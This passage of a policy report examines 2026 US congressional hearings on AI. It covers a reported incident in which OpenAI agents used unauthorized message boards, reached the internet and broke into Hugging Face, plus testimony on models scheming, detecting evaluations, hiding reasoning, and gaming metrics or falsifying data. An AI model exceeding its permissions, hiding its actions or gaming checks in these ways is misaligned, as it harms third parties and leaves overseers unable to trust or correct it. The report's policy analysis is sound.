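Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to Altman on September 9. By then Hawley chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, a position that gave him the power to open an investigation and call a hearing. In his letter, he asked 16 questions and requested company records by October 1.

Hawley said that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and was "reckless" to continue testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI's own account gives some support to the charge of recklessness. As The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* describes it, an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet, but did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt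 the affected service and resumed the evaluations in July, and the agents soon had a message board again. The company's security staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing part of its frontier model training while it improved security. It also said that the safeguards on its released products made models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, but the agents had been working inside OpenAI without those safeguards.

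Blumenthal focused on the outside investigation. In a letter (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026), he cited press reports that OpenAI had set the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Casar had said the data covered June 26 to July 13. By either account, the investigators could not study the first message boards, in May, or what happened after July 13. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how the company could have missed the posts for weeks.

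He also asked why OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 after acknowledging that it was "less monitorable". He thought this showed the need for mandatory independent audits. An outside investigator who depends on the company for access can report only what the company lets them see, and might not be given access again.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress that same week for mandatory national safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. So by September, OpenAI and its critics agreed that some disclosure should be compulsory, but had yet to agree on how much, or on whether an outsider could check it.

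### The hearing of September 30

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the hearing's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Five witnesses testified under oath:

- Painter, of METR.
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.
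- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University.
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, which sells cybersecurity to industrial companies.

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and would support a law that "materially raises the safety bar". Short notice is a fair excuse for a chief executive, but the company could presumably have offered someone else.

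His absence left nobody on the panel to speak for the developers, whereas Cruz's panel in May 2025 came from industry. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that the September witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would advance beyond their developers' control, though Hawley had chosen them.

### What the witnesses had observed

Painter's evidence was the most concrete. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of models' capabilities. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies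 might never report many of the incidents. If so, nobody outside the companies can say whether the July case was a rare accident or one of many. An unnamed OpenAI employee had told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while", but that is one person's account.

Hobbhahn said that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. He also said models were getting better at recognizing when they were being tested. Both claims rest partly on models' chain of thought, the text they write as they work through a problem. This text is unusually direct evidence when it includes an agent's plan to hide something from its operators.

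That evidence is getting harder to read. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English and did not fully make sense to them. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Other models could perhaps learn to translate the reasoning, but he called that "very brittle", presumably because people would then have to trust the model doing the translating.

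The House Democrats argued in August that what a model writes in its chain of thought may not be the real reason for its behavior, and they used this to question Anthropic's relatively comforting explanation. The same caution has to apply to alarming transcripts. The July case is stronger than most because the agents also did things that other people could verify, such as breaking into Hugging Face.

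Gaudette described a different kind of danger, in which someone used an AI system to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's physical equipment, then quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

In this case a person misused AI, and nothing in Gaudette's account suggests that the system disobeyed anyone, so it would have fit better in the June hearing on hackers. But it does show how much a simple precaution can achieve, and Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He thought AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial equipment, though not necessarily creating new ways to attack it. He asked Congress to update the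 law on sharing information about threats and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack, both of which they need whether the attacker is a person or an agent acting on its own.

### What Kokotajlo expected next

The most alarming testimony was about the future. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. Some steps in his argument were better supported than others.

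AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, he said, and the companies are starting to train models to do the rest of the research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. They would then have agent swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People who now manage AI systems would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI to know what was happening in their own company. If those agents pursued their own goals and hid it, as some did in July, people might not notice until it was too late.

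The July incident supports Kokotajlo's claim that agents sometimes act outside their instructions and hide it. He also had evidence that people were already following the work less closely. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Kokotajlo described the date as a guess. Writing code is also only part of research, which involves deciding what to investigate and working out what a result means.

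Hobbhahn thought the leading companies could have fully automated researchers within two years, which is close to Kokotajlo's date. Their agreement adds only a little support, since they work in the same small field and probably draw on much of the same evidence.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why misbehavior would become harder to detect. Models increasingly recognize when people are evaluating them, so he expected their behavior in tests to offer almost no evidence of what they would do elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less readable, and they are becoming so good at hacking that they might succeed in hiding what they have done. The testimony Congress had heard gave some support to each of these trends, but "almost no evidence" goes much further than that testimony justifies. OpenAI's evaluation in July did expose a great deal of bad behavior, even if the company was slow to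 notice it. Kokotajlo also said that the agents involved had apparently received reasonable scores on earlier alignment tests, which suggests that those tests missed something important.

Senator Hawley wanted an explanation for the July incident, though he said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction. His September letter had cited warnings of existential risk, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, but he was more concerned about the cyberattacks already happening.

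### Access, disclosure and a limit on computing power

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development and internal use. He also asked for better monitoring and for developers to keep the chain of thought readable. In the longer term, he wanted AI training to become as predictable as other kinds of engineering. Apollo would probably gain work if developers had to bring in outside evaluators. Even so, the July investigation illustrated the problem he wanted to solve, since METR arrived after the fact and saw only part of the record.

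Kokotajlo's first proposal was also about access. He said there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that METR could investigate only one incident. He compared this to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park to look into one death while forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs. He wanted developers to disclose to third parties their incident logs, how much computing power they devoted to making models safe, and anything that would help outsiders predict how fast models were improving.

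His second, far more drastic proposal was to limit how much computing power AI companies use for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs this way, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%, with the rest going to customers and safety research. He said that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all endorsed the idea of "pacing the frontier" but none of them had meaningfully slowed down, so the government should step in.

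Cutting the share from half to a tenth would remove four-fifths of the computing power these companies use for research. An inspector could in principle measure that share more easily than a model's intentions. But someone would have to define what counts as research and development, and much safety research involves training and studying new models. Companies would also have a strong incentive to relabel their work. The limit would slow improvements unrelated to automated research too, such as reducing a model's medical errors.

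LaCasse reports that Hawley flatly rejected one alternative, an antitrust exemption that AI companies were lobbying for. He objected to the companies "colluding any further" and writing their own rules. Without an exemption, companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. Hawley's position therefore makes it harder for them to limit their own pace and leaves more of that task to the government.

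### Should the developer pay?

Hawley favored letting people sue AI companies, as he had in 2023. He said of AI agents, "They're a product," and argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes a product that shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. He had just announced a liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

Ohm told the subcommittee that existing law already offered some recourse. State courts can hear claims over negligence or defective products, and federal and state laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for adapting old principles to new situations. But he expected many confusing decisions along the way and thought a clear statute would be better.

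Criminal law has a more basic problem, because hacking laws often require proof that someone intended to break in. In July the agents appear to have planned the intrusion, but no one at OpenAI is known to have intended it. A court can't imprison an agent, and it may not be able to treat the agent's plan as the company's intent.

Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also wanted strict liability for death, serious physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, which is hard when the developer holds all the records. The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside this rule, since nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing models may not count as critical infrastructure.

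The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology began testing existing law by suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

The White House also favored lawsuits, but as a substitute for new rules. Ohm's testimony shows a weakness in that position, since lawsuits can replace regulation only if the law gives victims a claim they can win. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that experts doubted whether current US law covers rogue agents.

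### Binding rules and the fear of China

On September 29, the day before the hearing, AI executives met Trump and Johnson at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which described controls and audits that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court.

Kim said there was a growing understanding that the country could not rely on such commitments, and that government had to make sure they were "not just empty declarations". Blumenthal urged senators to support his and Hawley's bill for a federal testing program. Roll Call found that the Democrats concentrated on mandatory standards and reviews, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stayed closer to Trump. But Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting, and Hawley was at odds with much of his party.

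Competition with China worried members of both parties. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, supported safeguards but warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits.

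Gallego challenged the assumption behind this. He asked why China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society that it controls so tightly. He had a point, since a government that fears unsupervised speech has at least as much reason to fear unsupervised software. But Beijing could keep such agents away from the public and still develop more powerful ones for the state. It could also try to control its agents and fail, as OpenAI just had. Ernst and Gallego were both predicting what a foreign government would do, and the hearing offered little evidence to decide between their predictions.

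Ernst's warning applies most to Kokotajlo's proposed limit on computing power, which is meant to slow American companies. Kokotajlo argued that the limit would slow China too, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. Ernst's warning is a much weaker argument against reporting incidents or admitting outside evaluators, which need not delay a model much.

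## How do lawmakers describe the benefits and dangers?

Speakers at the September hearing treated the July break-in as different kinds of problem. Hawley called AI agents a product and wanted the company to pay for the damage. Kokotajlo saw early evidence that people would lose control of more powerful systems. Ernst worried about what China would do if the United States paused. Researchers call this framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes one definition of the problem, its cause and its remedy.

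Political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known account of framing in 1993. In his view, a speaker frames an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable. A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy, though speakers often leave out one or two of these. In Entman's example, Americans who used the Cold War frame identified foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

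Framing AI as a security threat may be accurate, but it can still draw attention away from other problems, such as biased hiring tools.

### Six frames in the hearings

Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* identifies three prominent frames in American debates about AI policy: economic, geopolitical and ethical. The hearings since 2023 need a finer division. A race for export markets and an attack on a power grid are both geopolitical, but they suggest very different policies, and loss of control doesn't fit well under any of the three. The table below divides what members and witnesses have said into six frames and applies Entman's four parts to each.

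| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and scientific promise | Cures, discoveries and growth come later than they could | Too little research money, or rules that slow developers | Delay hurts the people who would have benefited | Fund research and keep rules light |
| Rivalry with China | The United States could lose its lead | Chinese investment and copying, and American delay | The Chinese Communist Party should not set the terms for the world | Build faster and restrict China's access to chips |
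| National security | Hackers or terrorists could use a model in an attack | Dangerous abilities spread before defenders are ready | Government has a duty to protect the public | Let officials test models and warn defenders |
| Faulty product | AI products injure people | Companies sell them without taking enough care | Whoever profits from a product should answer for it | Let victims sue and require safer design |
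| Loss of control | AI systems act against instructions and resist correction | Developers build systems they don't understand well enough | No company has the right to gamble with everyone's safety | Outside scrutiny, limits on development or a ban |
| Harm to rights, children and jobs | People lose privacy, fair treatment, safety or work | Companies and employers use AI with few limits | The public should not pay for private profit | Specific protections and better data on the effects |

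Lawmakers and witnesses differ most in the remedies they propose. In May 2025 Cruz used rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules. *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing on June 30, 2026, used the same rivalry to ask for investment in AI, robotics and chips. They also warned that the country could lose its technological edge if research is cut. A member who accepts that China is the main problem still has to decide whether regulation or a shortage of research money is holding America back.

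Some important complaints about AI fall outside the six. In late November 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of "business malfeasance" at Nvidia and abuse of power at the Commerce Department. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of such promises has separate categories for chips, data centers and the White House's ties to industry. These complaints are mostly about corruption, electricity or water, and examining a model would not address them.

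### A hearing on AI and discovery

Hearings about AI's dangers get more attention, which can distort the picture of what Congress hears. On December 1, 2026, Obernolte chaired a House Science subcommittee hearing called "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". The title strongly suggests that he preferred to emphasize the benefits. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the hearing more neutrally in a press release as "AI's Impact to the Scientific Enterprise", according to Targeted News Service.

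The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists four witnesses:

- Gevorg Grigoryan, co-founder and chief technology officer of Generate:Biomedicines, which uses AI to design protein drugs.
- Donald Overton Jr., head of A11yVets, whose name includes a common abbreviation for "accessibility".
- Olivia Gámez Holzhaus, founder of Rhodium Scientific, a company known for biology research in space.
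- Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.

None of these witnesses worked for a frontier developer. Cruz's 2025 panel had consisted entirely of people who sold AI or the equipment behind it. People who use AI in their own fields have less to gain from praising a particular model, though a company built on AI still has reasons to be enthusiastic about the technology.

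*Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026) compares the change in mathematics to a new Industrial Revolution. AI agents have solved many long-standing open problems, often for users with little expertise in the subject. Mathematicians used to study one problem at a time, but teams of people and AI tools can now survey thousands of questions at once. Calculations and proofreading that once took weeks or months can now take hours.

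This is unusually strong evidence of a benefit, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can confirm that a proof is correct. Tao said that AI does best at tasks like this, where people can check the result quickly and reliably. His evidence applies less directly to medicine, where an AI system may propose a drug in an afternoon but it takes a clinical trial to find out whether the drug works.

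Tao spent more of his statement on problems and dangers than on benefits. He recalled that the Green Revolution, which greatly increased crop yields in the 20th century, relieved famine but brought unhealthy diets and unsustainable farming. Mathematics now has a similar problem, he said, because answers arrive before anyone understands them. Students use AI to do their assignments and fail to develop their own intuition.

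Tao was more worried about work that is hard to check. AI tools have gamed the measures used to score them, applied mathematical models far outside their safe range and even falsified data to reach a goal. Human scientists do this too, but Tao warned that the safeguards designed to catch such misconduct could be "grossly inadequate" against a highly capable model. He wanted many more people trained to explain, audit and control AI systems.

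Tao also called for "strenuous testing and regulation of new models and capabilities", with help from federal science laboratories. Although the hearing was about benefits, his request was close to what Amodei had wanted in 2023. But Tao didn't specify in his statement whether the testing should come before release or whether a model that failed could still be sold, so the statement isn't enough to count him as a supporter of any particular bill.

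Members have also asked about AI's benefits at hearings on its dangers. At the December 2025 hearing on biology, Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said everyone had talked about "all sorts of scary things" and asked, "What about the good parts?" The House Committee on Energy and Commerce quotes him asking how AI could help researchers identify biological risks, so the benefits he had in mind included protection from some of the dangers.

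### How much do the parties differ?

Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes one of the few attempts to measure what members say. The group, a technology industry coalition, used an AI model to sort testimony from 28 AI hearings in 2023 by topic. The group found that Republicans were far more likely to mention China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to mention discrimination, misinformation and labor. Its announcement gives no percentages.

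The group also concluded that Congress began 2023 discussing a new federal agency and ended the year examining specific harms, sector by sector. That conclusion suits an industry coalition, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still promoting their licensing framework that fall. But the conclusion is consistent with the House task force's December 2024 recommendation of a sector-by-sector approach.

Two later surveys of individual members seem to disagree. One, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, found the results strikingly partisan. In it, Magaziner recalled Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, saying in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. At that time, according to the article, AI was one of the few subjects on which the parties worked together.

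*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found no such split on the narrower question of whether members take AGI seriously. One AI model searched for every member's public statements, and another scored them for how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The post found that few members had publicly taken AGI seriously. When it compared the scores with a measure of political ideology, those few were not concentrated on one side.

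Both findings can be true, since members may divide by party over whether AI is good for the country while a small number in each party worry about AGI. The LessWrong post describes its method as subjective and noisy, and acknowledges that AI wrote much of the software. The post used models released in 2024 and 2025, so it probably predates the break-in of July 2026.

No published study appears to count how often members of each party used each frame in the 2026 hearings. Such a count would be hard to interpret because Republicans have chaired every committee since January 2025. Any difference between the parties may reflect their roles, since the majority chooses the subject and the minority responds. *C-QUERI* (2025) introduces a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings that researchers could use to separate the effect of party from the effect of being in the majority.

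### The same frames in both parties

Without a count, the best evidence is what individual members have said. Members of both parties have used each of the six frames. Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on AI* quotes Lofgren, a Democrat, who spoke of AI's "untold benefits" at a House Science hearing in June 2023, then mentioned misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, from January 2026, reports that Obernolte, a Republican, expected AI to become a "foundational driver of innovation worldwide". Cruz and Cantwell, the leaders of their parties on Senate Commerce, both called AI a race in May 2025.

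National security has similar appeal. In July 2026 the Republican chair of House Science, Brian Babin of Texas, called better evaluation of AI "essential to both national security and American leadership" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*). In September Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, led a House hearing at which lawmakers heard that gaps in AI governance were a security risk. One witness, Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises, and argued that effective governance doesn't slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

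Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, have used the faulty-product frame most persistently. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that they introduced both the GUARD Act, which aims to shield children from chatbots, and their bill on evaluating advanced AI. A chatbot that is dangerous for children can be both a defective product and a harm to children, so the two frames overlap. They differ mostly in emphasis, since someone using the product frame blames the company's design, while someone using the harm frame starts with the people affected.

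Lawmakers now discuss the danger of losing control of AI, which was once a subject for a few specialists. At the June 2025 hearing on China, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including America, could lose control and create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. By September 2026, lawmakers from both parties were proposing policies in response to fears that developers were losing control of their models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

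Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went furthest, announcing legislation on September 3 to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanding a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He based his argument on AI companies' admissions that they might not be able to control what they were building.

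Both parties also worry about jobs, though the facts are less certain than the rhetoric suggests. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the Senate were pushing for better data on AI's effects on work in July 2026. Experts told Roll Call that the biggest change might be in the tasks people do rather than mass unemployment. Raw Story cited an estimate of 85,000 job cuts due to AI in early 2026. That is a lot of people, but American employers normally lay off more than a million workers every month, and it is hard to know how many of the 85,000 would have lost their jobs anyway.

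Representative Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces an account of a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, where lawmakers raised different concerns about AI. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal employees were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces use lethal force because it judged the action immoral. McGuire's fear is a form of loss of control, but he would presumably want a more obedient model, whereas many AI safety researchers would also want a model to refuse some orders.

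### One member, several frames

Members seldom frame AI in only one way. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft of a federal AI law in June 2026, Obernolte said it would promote innovation, protect Americans from emerging risks and keep the United States in the lead. Trahan, a Democrat, spoke of threats to national security and safety, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). A sponsor who needs votes from both parties has good reason to describe a bill in terms each party already likes.

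Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, covered an even wider range of benefits and dangers in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. He praised AI's potential in medicine and agriculture, but warned of young people losing their first jobs, families paying more for energy, extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism. He asked for independent evaluation of models and a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, because such systems might advance beyond human control.

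Hickenlooper never mentions China in the letter. He was writing to fellow Democrats just after they had won the midterms, and he called AI safety one of three priorities that could prove the party fit to govern. He might have emphasized different dangers to a Republican audience, so the letter is better evidence of what he thought would persuade Democrats than of how he privately ranks the dangers.

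At a hearing on December 2, Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, called for stronger protections for workers and communities, better cybersecurity and answers about Trump's involvement in the Nvidia affair (*Brown in AI Hearing*, 2026).

This overlap makes cooperation easier, but it can also hide disagreement. By mid-September, almost everyone involved was willing to say that AI was risky. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported at that time that Speaker Johnson favored a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself.

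### Who gets to describe the problem?

Witnesses supply many of the frames that members use, so it matters who gets invited. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of the subject. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and classifies them by employer. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses with identifiable employers. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, state and local governments 11%, universities and think tanks 8%, other nonprofits 8% and labor unions 2%.

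Six prominent Senate hearings on frontier AI from May 2023 to September 2026, those with Altman, Amodei, Smith, the former insiders, Cruz's panel and Painter, had 22 witness appearances in all. At least ten were by people speaking for companies, and none was by a serving federal official. These hearings are not a representative sample, but the absence of officials suggests a gap in government expertise. On most subjects an agency has experts who can contradict a company, but AI developers know far more than anyone in government about what their newest models can do.

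In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed recurring themes in the Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. For the four hearings described earlier, this is true only if former insiders are included. Five of the 13 witnesses spoke for companies, and four more had worked for a company or sat on its board. Those four were among the industry's sharpest critics, so a witness's background does not reliably predict how the witness will frame the issue.

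Witnesses' employers make some difference to the kind of information they provide. Ban and colleagues examined House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for words associated with analysis, as opposed to personal experience. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, while religious representatives and private citizens used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was modest, about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,900, and word counts don't measure the quality of the analysis. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot may use few analytical words and still tell a committee something that no laboratory test would have found.

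Who testifies also depends on the chair's purpose. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite more researchers and officials when they are exploring a subject, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups when they have a specific bill to consider. By that stage, members want to know who will support the bill and who will oppose it. If Congress takes up a testing bill in 2027, it may therefore hear less about how well the tests work while it is writing them into law.

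*Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties do more grandstanding, or speaking for political effect, when they question witnesses from universities and think tanks. Republicans do it more than Democrats and ask fewer analytical questions, especially of university scholars. The transcripts end in 2018, and the pattern may not hold for AI. At the June 2025 hearing, Republicans asked some of the most pointed technical questions, including Dunn's about sleeper agents and Moran's about AI that does its own research.

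From January 2027, Democrats will choose most of the witnesses while a Republican is still president. Ban and colleagues report that, under divided government, committees considering legislation have invited relatively fewer federal officials and more people from universities, think tanks and Congress's own agencies. CAISI's staff might therefore have less say over a testing law than outside evaluators such as METR. Investigations will be different because Democrats will want to question administration officials under oath.

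The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that, after that, the committees that had relied most on Congress's in-house experts invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Perhaps a committee needs some experts on staff to know which outsiders to call and what to ask them. On December 1, Tao asked the subcommittee to bring the office back.

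## Which descriptions of the risk call for review before release?

Government review of models before release makes most sense when the developer could not pay for the harm, victims would struggle to trace it to a model, and a test could plausibly reveal the danger in advance. Biological and cyber attacks fit these conditions best. Loss of control fits most of them, but people disagree about whether the tests would work. Other dangers can be serious without justifying review, because courts can deal with some harms after the fact and no test of a model would reveal certain others.

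### When checking first beats paying later

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches. He identified four considerations:

1. whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk
2. whether the firm could pay for all the harm it caused
3. whether anyone would sue it
4. how much each system costs to run.

If a firm understands its risks better than officials do, it can choose better precautions than they can, as long as it expects to pay for the damage. This favors liability, since AI developers do know far more about their models than the government does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that they know it earlier, and that some of their knowledge is hard to convey even under a reporting rule. But the paper treats this as a reason to make the developer show that its model is safe and have a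 regulator check the argument, which uses the developer's knowledge without relying on the developer's conclusions. The government also has some knowledge that developers lack, such as classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

The case for review before release is stronger when a developer couldn't pay for the harm its model might cause. A company worth $20 billion whose model could do $100 billion in damage can lose only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Google could pay much more than a startup, so liability would deter Google more even if their models were equally dangerous. And if people lost control of AI as completely as Bengio fears, there might be no working court to award damages.

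Insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to inspect its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers' influence extends only as far as the law makes developers liable. The article argues that no-fault rules, such as the strict liability Ohm proposed, generally work well with insurance because they give companies fewer grounds to dispute payment. But insurers have limited money too, and would probably cap their coverage far below the cost of a pandemic.

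Victims might also never sue, or might lose. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many frontier developers are already exposed to negligence claims, since they have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised to follow safety standards. A court could treat those standards as evidence of reasonable care. Proving that a particular model caused the injury is harder, since a hacker might use several models, including an open-weight copy that nobody can trace. The paper notes that courts sometimes can't establish causation even in controlled medical settings, and it recommends that developers document their work thoroughly.

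Some proposals would deliberately make lawsuits rarer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims (private suits for injury) over what users do with their models. Developers would still be liable for their own use of a model and under consumer protection and civil rights laws. If Congress adopted this protection, preventing misuse would depend mostly on the oversight that companies accepted in return.

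The cost of running reviews before release depends on how many companies the law covers. Courts spend money only after someone complains, whereas reviewers have to examine every covered model, including the harmless ones. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so this would be less wasteful than in an industry with thousands of small firms. CAISI already tests these companies' models on a small budget, and delaying releases would probably cost much more than the testing.

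Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on typical accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. A chatbot that gives one customer bad financial advice resembles the typical accident. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is much closer to the hazards he thought needed direct rules.

Congress can use both regulation and liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining them is generally better, because regulators know too little about the risk and firms take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer add a reason that should appeal to developers. When society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, fear of lawsuits can discourage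 useful products. The government can then help by finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting standards, with reduced liability, or sometimes none, for firms that comply. Hawley would presumably object to reducing liability.

### A simple test

Shavell's considerations do not tell a legislator how long a review should take. For that, it helps to compare the expected benefit with the cost. Review is worthwhile when

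p × q × H > C

where:

- p is the chance that a model causes grave harm after the developer has taken its own precautions
- q is the chance that review finds the fault and gets it fixed
- H is the size of the harm
- C is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.1%, q is 30% and H is $100 billion. The expected benefit of review is then 0.001 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $30 million. If delay costs $1 million a day and the testing itself costs very little, a 30-day review also costs about $30 million, so neither reviewing the model nor skipping the review is clearly better.

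Doubling p to 0.2% would justify a delay of up to 60 days. If delay cost $10 million a day, the original $30 million would justify only three days. That daily cost may be more realistic for a leading developer. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, though postponing one model delays only part of that. C should also include what customers lose while they wait.

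Liability affects p because a developer that expects to pay for harm takes more precautions, so review is worth more where the threat of a lawsuit is weak. The value of q depends on what reviewers add. If they only repeat the developer's tests, q will be close to zero, however good those tests are. It will also be lower if officials have early access but no power to block a release than if they can insist on a fix, because the company can ignore their warnings.

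### How each description changes the answer

The six ways of describing AI in the hearings emphasize different parts of this calculation.

| Description | What it changes | Case for review |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and scientific promise | Raises C, because people wait longer for benefits | Weaker |
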